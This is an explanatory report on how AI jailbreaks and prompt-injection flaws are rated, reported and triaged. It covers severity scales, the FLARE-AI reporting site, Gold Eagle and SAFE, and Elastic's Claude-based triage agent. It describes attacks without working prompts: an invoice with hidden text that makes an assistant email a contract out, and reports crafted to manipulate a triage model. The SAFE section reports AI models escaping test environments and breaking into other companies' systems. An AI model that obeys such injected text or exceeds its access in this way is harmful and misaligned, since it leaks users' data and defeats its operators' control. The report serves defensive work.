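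Officials would use CNAS's axes separately, without adding them into a score, to choose a response. Responses range from a patch, through limiting access to verified users, to cutting off public access. This leaves more to judgement but, unlike a single level, lets officials see why a jailbreak is serious.

### The moving baseline

Both scales rate jailbreaks against tools that keep improving. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of cyber task, in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models substantially exceeded that trend. Doubling every 4.7 months is almost sixfold growth in a year. A jailbreak that gives attackers an expert-level advantage now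 may give them none a year later, even if the company never fixes it.

One objection is that a jailbreak's score falls while the danger remains. If several models can write the same harmful code, each company can truthfully report that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing. The scales also make one company's rating depend on its competitors' safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a working universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rater who counts cheaply jailbroken models as existing tools will give lower scores to jailbreaks of better-protected models.

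Triage decides where to spend limited effort. An attacker who can get the same help elsewhere for $58 loses little when Anthropic closes a gap in Fable, so engineers should first close the gaps that give attackers help they can't get from other tools. This is a sound way for one company to order its repairs, but it is a poor measure of the danger the public faces from all models together, which a government would need to track separately.

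Raters can reduce the confusion by recording the date, the model and the tools they compared it with. They should also re-rate a technique when it works on a new model. The baseline usually lowers scores, but an old technique can become more serious if a company releases a stronger model that is still vulnerable to it.

An older scoring system avoids the baseline entirely. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, combines the share of vendors affected (BV), the share of models affected (BM), how far attackers can adapt the technique to other subjects (RT), and the average quality of the answers (FD):

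score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

0DIN gives the example of a technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95. The score doesn't fall when other tools start to offer the same help. However, the formula has no term for what attackers could already do, so a technique that reliably extracts publicly available information can score highly. 0DIN's formula gives a higher score to a technique that works on many companies' models, while Anthropic's scale gives a lower score when the same help is widely available. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding whom to warn, and Anthropic's for judging how much an attacker gains.

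### Developers grading themselves

The companies that wrote these scales also sell the models, and a company with a new product has reasons to give jailbreaks of it low scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software vendors maintaining their own severity system. It recommends that an organization with wider membership take charge, preferably OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, which is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the recommendation, but the concern about vendors owning the scales still applies.

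The Forum's version is harder for outsiders to check in one respect, because a rater has to know how well the model attacks without its safeguards to award a 3 for capability gain. Outsiders can rarely run the model without safeguards, so they would have to trust the developer or a government tester with access. The Forum's member companies already make related judgements alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how each member sets the level of cyber ability that triggers stronger safeguards, then decides whether its model has reached it.

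Published criteria partly address the commercial conflict of interest. If a company rates a jailbreak CJS-0, other people can ask which tools it used for comparison and repeat the test, which they could not do with a private rubric. CNAS's proposal would remove the conflict by having CAISI and the National Security Agency assess the risk themselves, although the dispute over Fable suggests that government agencies can have political reasons for a high or low rating.

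Outsiders can also measure some of the axes directly. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, which measures breadth. The cost of finding a universal attack measures discoverability. FAR.AI found none for two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost above $14,200 for each.

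That figure depends on the attacks FAR.AI tried, which it assembled from publicly documented techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A high measured cost therefore shows that the cheap, known methods fail, and a rater should lower the estimate as soon as a better method appears. FAR.AI's tests also don't measure capability gain, the score in dispute over Fable.

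### Adding up the scores

Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give an order, but they don't show how much worse each step is. Adding them assumes that a point on one axis is worth the same as a point on any other. Four ratings from 0 to 3 can total 6 in 44 ways. One is an expert-level technique that works across many attacks but only a few specialists could find or use (3, 3, 0, 0). Another gives a slight advantage on a single target, but anyone can look it up and use it with a little skill (1, 0, 2, 3). The first needs secrecy and a thorough repair, while a quick filter might stop the second.

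There is a reasonable mathematical defence of adding. Suppose each point multiplies the expected harm by the same factor r. A jailbreak with scores a, b, c and d then causes harm in proportion to

r^a × r^b × r^c × r^d = r^(a + b + c + d)

Adding the scores therefore amounts to multiplying the harms, which fits Anthropic's intention that each level be several times more serious than the last. Multiplying how bad an attack is by how likely it is also makes sense.

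Capability gain needs a special rule because a score of 0 in the formula multiplies the harm by r^0, which is 1, so it does not cancel the other scores. Without the stop at zero or the Forum's ceiling, a technique that adds no capability would still total 9 out of 12 if it were broad, easy and public.

The defence works only if the points are equal steps. Someone would have to show, for example, that a technique becoming public adds as much harm as its output improving from slightly helpful to very helpful. Without that evidence, the total is a rough guide to ranking, and a triage team should keep the four separate scores with every report. The floor and ceiling also help, because they limit how far a high popularity score can make up for a low capability score.

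### Whether the criteria carry over to biology

Both scales cover only cyberattacks, although the most closely guarded jailbreak programmes concern biological weapons. The same axes would probably work for biological weapons, but the scores on them would need new definitions.

A jailbreak's breadth matters more in biology than in cybersecurity. In its report on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic expects that someone misusing a model to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it is most concerned about highly effective universal jailbreaks. In cybersecurity, a single answer that reveals an unknown flaw in common software can cause serious damage. A scale that gives breadth the same points in both domains would therefore suit one better than the other. Even so, a narrow jailbreak could supply the one step that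 a skilled biologist is missing, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider narrow jailbreaks in high-risk domains dangerous.

Capability gain is harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic could give Amazon's code to eight other models and check whether they found the same flaws, but nobody can safely test whether a set of answers leads to a working weapon. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that cybersecurity skills are easy to validate, while safe tests can't perfectly reproduce an advanced laboratory. Someone rating a biology jailbreak would have to rely on expert opinion about how much an answer adds to published papers, which makes the score less certain.

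Ease of weaponization would change most. A jailbroken model can write and run a cyberattack, but a weapon maker still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, even if the jailbreak works on the first try. Without a separate score for that practical work, the scale would overstate the danger of an easy jailbreak. CNAS's axes would need less rewriting, since CNAS described them for dangerous content of any kind.

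### What CVSS suggests about consistency

The security industry has used CVSS as a common language for nearly two decades, but it has worked less well for deciding what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses more than 1,400 features to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Its third version can help an organization cover the same risk with one eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has replaced CVSS-based federal repair rules with a decision framework called SSVC.

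The jailbreak scales include likelihood from the start, which improves on a severity score alone. But their likelihood scores are judgements about how easy a technique looks, while EPSS uses data about real attacks. Developers could check their judgements by recording which rated jailbreaks later turn up in their misuse monitoring. Neither scale accounts for where a company uses the model. The same technique is much more serious against an agent that controls live business systems than against a customer service chatbot, so each customer will still have to adjust the rating.

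A score that predicts attacks well is of limited use if two raters can't agree on it. CVSS ratings can differ: Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave the EchoLeak flaw different severity levels. Jailbreak raters have a harder comparison to make, because they must decide which other tools to include and what those tools can do at the time.

Small disagreements also add up. If two raters agree on each of four axes 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four only about 41% of the time. Their final levels should match more often, because some disagreements will cancel out or leave the level unchanged. A disagreement over whether capability gain is 0 or 1 is worse, because that score determines whether Anthropic's rater scores the other axes.

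The Forum could measure this during its planned tests by having raters at several companies, a government agency and an independent laboratory score the same reports without seeing each other's scores. The reports should include cases near the boundary between no gain and a small gain, and cases near the top level. Anthropic has promised to start deploying protections immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, so a disagreement over the top level could affect how soon that work starts.

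## FLARE-AI: one labelled report sent to every affected party

A shared severity scale helps only the companies that receive the report. Text that hijacks one company's assistant may hijack several others, but each company has its own reporting form, so a researcher must fill in every form to warn them all. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that warning a dozen organizations this way could take a day or more.

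FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is a free, open-source website that aims to replace these forms with one. Anyone can use it to describe a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The site turns the answers into a standard report that software can read. The reporter can download the report or have the site send it to developers, coordinators and databases. The academics and security specialists who built it published their paper in June 2026 and released a demonstration version on July 1.

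### Problems with the existing forms

Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 reporting systems, including forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, from coordinators such as CERT/CC, and from public collections of AI failures such as the AI Incident Database. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine people from AI developers and three from bug bounty platforms. Security researchers tried early versions of the new form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

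The paper identifies five recurring problems. The first is that people can't find the right reporting channel. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels, and only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Companies also differ in what they accept and the terms they use for it. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme.

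The forms also vary widely in length. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the one from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI, has 53. Recipients want detail because it speeds up triage, but long forms discourage people from reporting. Recipients also said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide what to handle first. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about this.

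The fourth problem arises after submission. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for coordinating with other organizations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may share the flaw. Finally, some evidence is illegal even to possess, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, and only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on this.

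The comparison covers the questions on the forms and what the forms' owners say they do with the answers. It does not measure how quickly reported problems were fixed, so it can't show whether MITRE's 53 fields lead to better triage than OpenAI's seven.

### Filling in the form

Suppose the researcher who found the invoice attack uses test accounts to try it on three companies' assistants, which run on different models, and each assistant sends a contract to the outside address. The next table shows how the researcher might fill in FLARE-AI's main fields and which triage decision each answer helps with.

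| Field | Answer | Triage decision |
|---|---|---|
| Has harm already occurred? | No, only in tests | Whether to respond to an incident or repair a flaw |
| Could someone use it with bad intent? | Yes | Whether security staff should handle it |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No | Whether the site can accept the report |
| System, version and access channel | Three named assistants, used through their websites | Which product to test, and who owns it |
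| Time and session ID | The date and ID of each test | Which logs to examine |
| Description and steps to reproduce | Hidden text in an invoice makes the assistant email out a contract | Whether the report is valid |
| Test statistics | Worked in 14, 9 and 3 of 20 attempts | How many attempts to make before closing the report |
| Impact and type of harm | Loss of confidentiality, privacy | How serious it is, and which specialists to involve |
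| Severity for individuals and for society | High for a victim, moderate for society | How serious it is |
| Attacker's resources | The ability to send an email | How easily someone could exploit it |
| Affected groups | Businesses and their staff | Whom to warn |
| Potential policy violation | The vendors' privacy policies | Whether it is in scope |
| Reporter's country | United Kingdom | Which legal duties apply |
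| Plans for publication | In 90 days, after a fix | How soon to act |
| Recipients | The three vendors and CERT/CC | Who should handle it |

FLARE-AI uses the answers about harm and bad intent to sort reports into four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. These answers also determine which later questions appear, so someone reporting an accidental leak doesn't have to describe an attacker's resources. If the report involves child abuse material, the site refuses it and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

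Severity has separate entries for individuals and society because academics pointed out that some flaws, such as a model flattering its users, do little harm to each person but a lot in total. The reporter's rating is only a suggestion, since each vendor still applies its own scale.

The test statistics matter in this report because the attack's success rate differs between vendors. If all three vendors applied OpenAI's 50% rule, only the first would accept the report, although the flaw is the same. At the third vendor, where the attack works about 15% of the time, an analyst would need 19 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. But FLARE-AI requires only six of up to 30 fields, and those six don't include the test statistics or the steps to reproduce. This keeps the form short but lets through reports that lack what an analyst needs most.

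A complete form can still contain wrong answers. The paper's sample report describes a researcher extracting part of the weights of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but its system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo. A team that relied on that field would test the wrong model. The sample also records that real-world harm had occurred, although the researcher discovered the flaw through testing. Analysts therefore need to check the labels against the description before sorting reports by them.

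### Labels at intake

The person who receives a report should label six things, because different people will need them later:

- **Technique.** For the invoice, this is indirect prompt injection. The label helps analysts find earlier reports of the same kind.
- **Entry point.** This is an email attachment, so the engineers responsible for incoming mail should be involved.
- **Affected component.** The assistant's email tool sent the contract, and its owners can restrict it.
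- **Consequence.** A private document reached an outsider. Severity tables such as Microsoft's depend mainly on this label.
- **Harm area.** This is privacy. A report about weapons would need a different specialist.
- **Model version.** The team needs it to reproduce the attack, and to check whether the flaw returns in a later version.

A reporter can supply most of these labels but often has to guess at the component. Academics who tried the form objected to a question about the factors responsible for a flaw, because outsiders usually can't tell whether the training data or the system prompt caused it. The vendor should therefore fill in or correct the component label after reproducing the attack. Accurate labels also make a report more useful for training a safeguard.

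### Four vocabularies for one report

FLARE-AI takes its flaw categories from OWASP's lists of common AI risks and its harm categories from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents. MITRE ATLAS, another labelling scheme, lists the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems. AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

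McHugh divides an injection into seven parts: the harmless-looking document that carries it, its route to the model, how it is hidden, the text that makes the model treat it as an instruction, how it gains power, the attacker's goal, and the route by which results get back to the attacker. Under "gaining power", McHugh separates attacks that overcome a model's refusals from attacks that misuse permissions an assistant already has.

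The table applies the four vocabularies to the invoice and to the earlier jailbreak, in which an employee uses a made-up story to get an email for stealing passwords.

| Vocabulary | Invoice attack | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 (2025) | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for planting instructions and taking out data | Techniques for getting past safeguards |
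| NIST AI 100-2 | Goal: private data. Capability: control over a document the model reads | Goal: misuse of the model. Capability: ordinary access to the chat |
| McHugh's components | Indirect delivery by email, misuse of existing permissions, theft of data, results sent by email | Direct delivery in the chat, refusals overcome, harmful content, results shown in the chat |

OWASP gives both reports the same label because it treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OpenAI's public safety programme accepts injections that hijack a user's agent but excludes jailbreaks, so an analyst there can't tell from the OWASP label alone whether to accept the report. If the label also included McHugh's distinction between overcoming refusals and misusing permissions, the analyst usually could.

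Vocabularies for attacks fit accidental leaks poorly. When the assistant reveals a colleague's sick leave to an employee who asked an innocent question, there is no attacker, so McHugh's model has no objective to record. Vocabularies for incidents, meanwhile, don't describe attacks well. *When it comes to AI incidents*, on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that the organization's common framework for reporting AI incidents lacks information needed to handle security cases. FLARE-AI avoids part of this problem by recording the harm and the possibility of an attack separately.

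More detailed labels also make duplicates easier to recognize, provided the analyst compares the right labels. Suppose one injection makes an assistant email a contract to an outsider, and another leaks the same contract through an image link. The attacker's objective is the same, but restricting the email tool would stop only the first. McHugh counts two attacks as the same technique only if other parts match too, including the return route. A triage team should apply the same test before closing either report as a duplicate.

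It's unclear how consistently people would apply these labels. McHugh gives rules for choosing between them but expects analysts to disagree about the boundaries between objectives. As evidence that structured labels help, McHugh cites a study in which giving GPT-5 a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques raised its detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%. That study used a different set of labels, as McHugh acknowledges, and it measured detection rather than agreement between analysts. FLARE-AI's builders could test agreement by asking several recipients to label the same reports independently.

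### From FLARE-AI to CERT/CC

One of the site's working connections is to VINCE, the online system CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs among vendors. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI security incident team review the report there. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and firms that build the model into their own products. They can also issue a CVE identifier and publish a vulnerability note to warn users.

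Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI incident team and advised on FLARE-AI, says the review is useful because a reporter may notice a problem in one product without checking whether others share the weakness. In the invoice case, CERT/CC could ask vendors whose assistants the researcher never tested to try the attack themselves.

CERT/CC might issue several CVE identifiers for the invoice attack, because each vendor can fix its own assistant independently. A single vulnerability note could then link those identifiers. A jailbreak that only produces text is less likely to get an identifier, and the reviewers may decide that CERT/CC has nothing to coordinate.

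Researchers can also report directly to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). On its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, they provide the product, the version, a technical description and the conditions an attack needs. CERT/CC shares the reporter's contact details with vendors unless the reporter objects. The form has no separate field for the success rate, so a reporter has to put it in the description.

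The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) announced that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would launch its own reporting system, VINCE-NT, on September 17, 2026. After November 17, CISA would accept reports only through VINCE-NT, while researchers could still use the older system to reach CERT/CC. Unless FLARE-AI also connects to VINCE-NT, researchers who want CISA to act would have to submit their reports there separately, which partly defeats the purpose of a single submission.

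### How far the routing works

FLARE-AI's final page suggests recipients based on the earlier answers, and the reporter can change the selection. Longpre and colleagues describe a list of dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators. The site would reach them through a mix of direct software connections and official email addresses. They write that several organizations have committed to connect to the site. CERT/CC, MITRE and the model-hosting company Hugging Face worked with them on the routing, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave advice on the design.

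Zhu and colleagues wrote in July that, at launch, the site delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. They did not name those organizations. For everyone else, the site produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. The researcher with the invoice attack might therefore reach CERT/CC through the site but still have to send the file to some or all of the three vendors.

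Advising on FLARE-AI's design also doesn't commit a company to act on the reports it receives. Google, for example, can help improve the form and still reject a jailbreak report as out of scope. There are no results yet on whether FLARE-AI increases the number of useful reports or reduces triage time. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research.

FLARE-AI could even add to the workload. If a report goes to 12 recipients, 12 teams may each reproduce the flaw. Some of that work is necessary because each vendor has a different product, but coordinators and databases may repeat each other's checks. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports, so it can't easily tell a second reporter that someone has already submitted the same flaw. Security researchers warned the builders that many slightly different versions of one report could flood the system, and suggested comparing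 reports by meaning instead of exact wording.

Coordinators are already busy. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's vulnerability team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in 2026, a clear increase from a year earlier.

### An independent clearinghouse

FLARE-AI forwards reports without assessing them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to do both for jailbreaks. It would check the identity of everyone who submits a report, rate each report on a common scale with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would then have a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish.

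The participating companies would fund rewards, and the organization would publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and how long they took to fix. This would remove much of the conflict of interest in companies grading their own products, though an organization that depends on their money would need firm rules to stay independent. The identity checks would also exclude people who will only report anonymously, while FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard FLARE-AI as a first step towards such an organization.

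### Gold Eagle

The US government also has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, but it mainly handles flaws in ordinary software rather than in AI systems. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2, 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding such flaws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, it is meant to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, validate them, and prioritize repairs and patches. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it jointly, and companies take part voluntarily.

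According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Those that meet CISA's disclosure requirements become cases in the agency's existing coordination system. The invoice attack might qualify because it exposes data through a software product, but a jailbreak that produces a dangerous answer probably would not.

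Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. When it launched in July, officials had not explained how they would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). That omission is serious because the service collects unpatched flaws from many companies, and a single break-in could expose all of those flaws.

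### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Under it, one large developer could tell another about a jailbreak without involving the researcher who reported it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Until members publish this, outsiders can't tell whether a report to one is likely to reach the others. The agreement also leaves out developers outside the Forum, whose models may have the same weakness.

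Researchers can sometimes warn other companies themselves. Anthropic explicitly allows people who report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to tell other affected vendors. The non-disclosure agreements in older programmes leave it unclear whether researchers may do this.

### SAFE

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect reports of what went wrong in use, including near misses. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft of the proposal on August 4, 2026. The draft followed incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which helped write the proposal.

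Members would have to report an AI system that breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would warn affected organizations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. Customers would hear of a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

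Members would also keep the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, and the agent's permissions at the time. With a complete record, analysts could see how data left a company even if they could not repeat the attack.

SAFE is suited to failures that have no patch. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, argues that when an agent uses access it should never have had, there may be no vulnerability identifier to publish. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because companies otherwise keep them private. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls to prevent them.

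The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still lists SAFE as a request for comments. The draft gives companies no legal protection when they report their own failures. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been very little resistance, but members may become less willing to report failures when a report could help someone sue them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance, so SAFE could miss many incidents involving two of the most widely used families of models.

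### How widely to share a working attack

Each extra recipient increases the risk that an attack will leak. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a report before the vendors finish their repairs, and the leaks are independent. With 12 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. But a vendor that never hears of the attack can't repair its product, and attackers may discover the flaw without a leak.

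Let q be the extra chance of a leak from telling one more vendor, and H the total harm if the attack leaks. Let p be the chance that attackers find it independently during the same period, and h the harm that the vendor could then prevent because of the warning. Telling the vendor reduces expected harm if

p × h > q × H

If q is 1% and p is 20%, the warning is worthwhile when the vendor could prevent more than 5% of the total harm. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure them precisely for a real report, but the comparison helps in deciding whom to warn. The case for telling a vendor is stronger when it has many users and can make a repair quickly. There is little reason to send a working attack to a company that can't act on it.

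The invoice attack is therefore well suited to wide sharing among vendors, because each can restrict its email tool. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons is a much harder case because H is very large and a vendor may have no quick and reliable repair. A coordinator could first describe the general method to the affected developers, then send the working prompt only to those that need it to test their safeguards and can store it securely.

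Longpre and colleagues recognize that a system for spreading reports could help attackers. They want developers to receive full technical details and incident databases to receive only the public information. Reporters can also choose to keep the file on their own computers. But the site preselects both developers and databases as recipients, so a reporter describing an attack that still works should check the list and remove anyone who doesn't need the report yet. The paper's sample report is a poor model for this because it includes a general flaw database among its channels and sets a disclosure timeline of one to 30 days, well short of the customary 90.

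## Elastic's AI triage agent and the errors of automated severity scoring

AI has made vulnerability reports much easier to write than to check. Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, received more than 1,390 reports through its bug bounty in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. In Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, Kakavas (2026) estimates that checking each report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. Six months of reports would therefore take between 695 and 1,390 hours, roughly full-time work for one engineer. Elastic built an AI agent to make the first assessment.

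### More reports, and a changing share of valid ones

Elastic's bounty runs on the platform HackerOne, where the surge began in February 2026 with the release of more capable models. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that HackerOne's volume in the third quarter was the highest on record and 130% above a year earlier. Kara Sprague says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO* that since January 2025 submissions to bounty platforms have grown 2.8 times and valid reports 1.9 times, so the valid share has fallen by about a third. Sprague could not say how much of the growth comes from AI, because it is hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote a report.

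Reports about flaws in AI products are also increasing. Sprague puts the rise in valid reports at 222%, while the number of programmes that accept them doubled in two years. TechNadu's *Filtering Noise from Malicious Activity by Combining Automation, Human Judgment, and Governance* cites an earlier HackerOne report that put the rise for prompt injection at 540%. With more products in scope, researchers would find more flaws even if the products were no less secure than before.

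The share of valid reports can change quickly. At curl, a free data-transfer tool that ships with Windows and macOS, more than 15% of reports used to be real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% were in 2025, founder Daniel Stenberg told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. By April the share was back to 15% or 16%, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg put the rate at four to five times that of 2024.

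For every 100 reports curl received in 2024, it received about 200 in 2025, of which fewer than ten described real vulnerabilities. By spring 2026 it was receiving 400 to 500 on the same scale, of which perhaps 60 to 80 were real. The end of the bounty and the better models could each explain why the share of real vulnerabilities recovered. Either way, a filter tuned to the 2025 reports would have been far too strict a year later.

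### How Elastic's agent works

HackerOne's own AI screens submissions first, and Elastic's agent receives only those that it marks for validation. Anthropic's Claude then analyses each report in eight stages:

1. Summarize the claim, the affected product and the supposed impact.
2. Decide whether the behaviour is a flaw or a feature working as designed.
3. Work out who could realistically carry out the attack and what they would gain.
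4. Check that Elastic still supports the affected version.
5. Score the flaw with CVSS.
6. Decide whether a machine could reproduce the attack.
7. Recommend rejecting the report, reproducing the attack, accepting the flaw as theoretical, or asking the researcher for more information.
8. Re-examine the analysis for signs that it copied the researcher's wording or severity.

Kakavas considers the third stage the most important. If an attack requires administrator rights and an administrator can already read the same data, the attacker gains almost nothing. Scoring capability gain on the jailbreak rating scales involves similar reasoning.

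Elastic also gives the agent rules specific to Elastic's products. For example, a single request that crashes a server counts as a bug, but flooding the server with thousands of requests is out of scope. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports Elastic receives describe flooding. The rules also include the share of past reports that Elastic accepted in each category, which ranges from under 10% to over 50%. The agent requires stronger evidence in categories where few reports have been valid.

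A separate adversarial review follows, also using Claude. The reviewing model scores the original report before seeing the first analysis. It then checks whether the attacker is realistic, whether the first analysis applied Elastic's rules, and whether that analysis simply repeated the researcher's claims. It can agree, adjust the score, or disagree, in which case the report goes straight to an engineer. In testing, this review caught errors in roughly 15% of cases.

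If the analysis recommends reproducing the flaw, the system starts a new virtual machine (a computer simulated on a larger one), installs the relevant Elastic software and follows the researcher's steps. The machine shuts down after 30 minutes. About half of these attempts confirm the flaw. Many of the others fail because the researcher tested an old version. It's unclear how many reports get this far. Kakavas writes that the agent rejects about 70% at the analysis stage and that about 40% of the rest go on to reproduction, which would be 12% of all reports. Elsewhere, Kakavas puts the share that reach reproduction at about 30%.

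The results go into an internal comment on the HackerOne report, and a person makes the final decision. The agent typically costs about $2 per report, or roughly $2,800 for the first half of 2026. Kakavas does not say how much of the engineers' time the agent saves.

### When a report attacks the triage model

Strangers write vulnerability reports, so a model that reads them is exposed to indirect prompt injection. A bounty hunter could hide an instruction in a report to rate the flaw Critical, skip part of the analysis or reveal internal information. Kakavas calls this the most likely attack on the system because anyone can submit a report.

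Elastic's main defence is to limit what the agent can do. The agent saves its results to storage, and separate software posts them as the internal comment. A hijacked agent could mislead an engineer but could not pay a bounty or write to the researcher.

The adversarial review is a weaker defence against injection. It reads the same report using the same family of models, so text that fools the first analysis may also fool the review. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes a similar agent at the software company Splunk, which uses two independent AI reviewers for code validation, running on different models when possible. The agent's rule is to treat everything in a report as evidence and never as an instruction. This is sensible, but an injection succeeds when a model fails to follow that rule.

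Reproducing an attack is dangerous in another way, because the steps may include a stranger's code. Elastic therefore analyzes reports and reproduces attacks on separate machines. The analysis machine holds the report data but never runs the code. The reproduction machine runs it in a container without internet access and can't read Elastic's archive of reports. If the code escapes the container, it reaches only a temporary machine with few credentials. The separation also saves money, since most reports need only the smaller analysis machine.

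An attacker could also try to change the agent's standards gradually by sending many carefully written reports. This can't work at Elastic for now because the agent doesn't learn from the outcomes of reports. Elastic plans to add such learning, which would expose the agent to this attack unless people check the lessons first, as they do at Splunk. HackerOne (2026) offers bounties to researchers who find ways to manipulate its own AI system.

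### What 85% agreement means

Elastic compared the agent's recommendations with human decisions on 764 past reports. The two agreed 85% of the time and disagreed on about 115 reports. If people had rejected about 70% of these reports, as the agent does, a program that rejected every report would have agreed with them 70% of the time. The agent would then have made half as many errors as that program.

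Kakavas does not divide the 115 disagreements into wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but other figures allow a rough estimate. In a tuning sample of 300 reports, people had accepted 68% of those the agent would have accepted. The next table applies that share to the 764 reports and assumes the agent passed 30% of them.

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent passed | 156 | 73 |
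| Agent rejected | 42 | 493 |

On these assumptions, the agent would reject 42 of 198 valid reports, or about one in five. An agent that rejected every report would score 74%. The real split could be quite different, because Elastic chose the sample to represent particular groups of reports.

The 42 wrong rejections would probably do more harm than the 73 wrong acceptances. A wrong acceptance wastes perhaps an hour of an engineer's time and a few dollars on reproduction. A wrong rejection leaves a real flaw open, and the researcher who found it may publish it. Engineers at Elastic can correct the agent's rejections, but they might stop reading them carefully because more than nine in ten would be right. Splunk's agent must find positive proof before it rejects a report. For example, it must show that two reports have the same root cause before it calls one a duplicate.

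When Elastic ran the agent on its full history of 3,317 reports, the agent accepted too many reports of injection flaws, such as SQL injection, and rejected too many reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser. Access control was the hardest category. Some of these problems had not been apparent in the sample of 300.

The 85% may also be too high, because Elastic tuned the rules on its full history and Kakavas does not say whether it excluded the 764 reports. In August 2026, the agent had been processing new reports for several weeks, but Elastic had not published the agent's accuracy on them.

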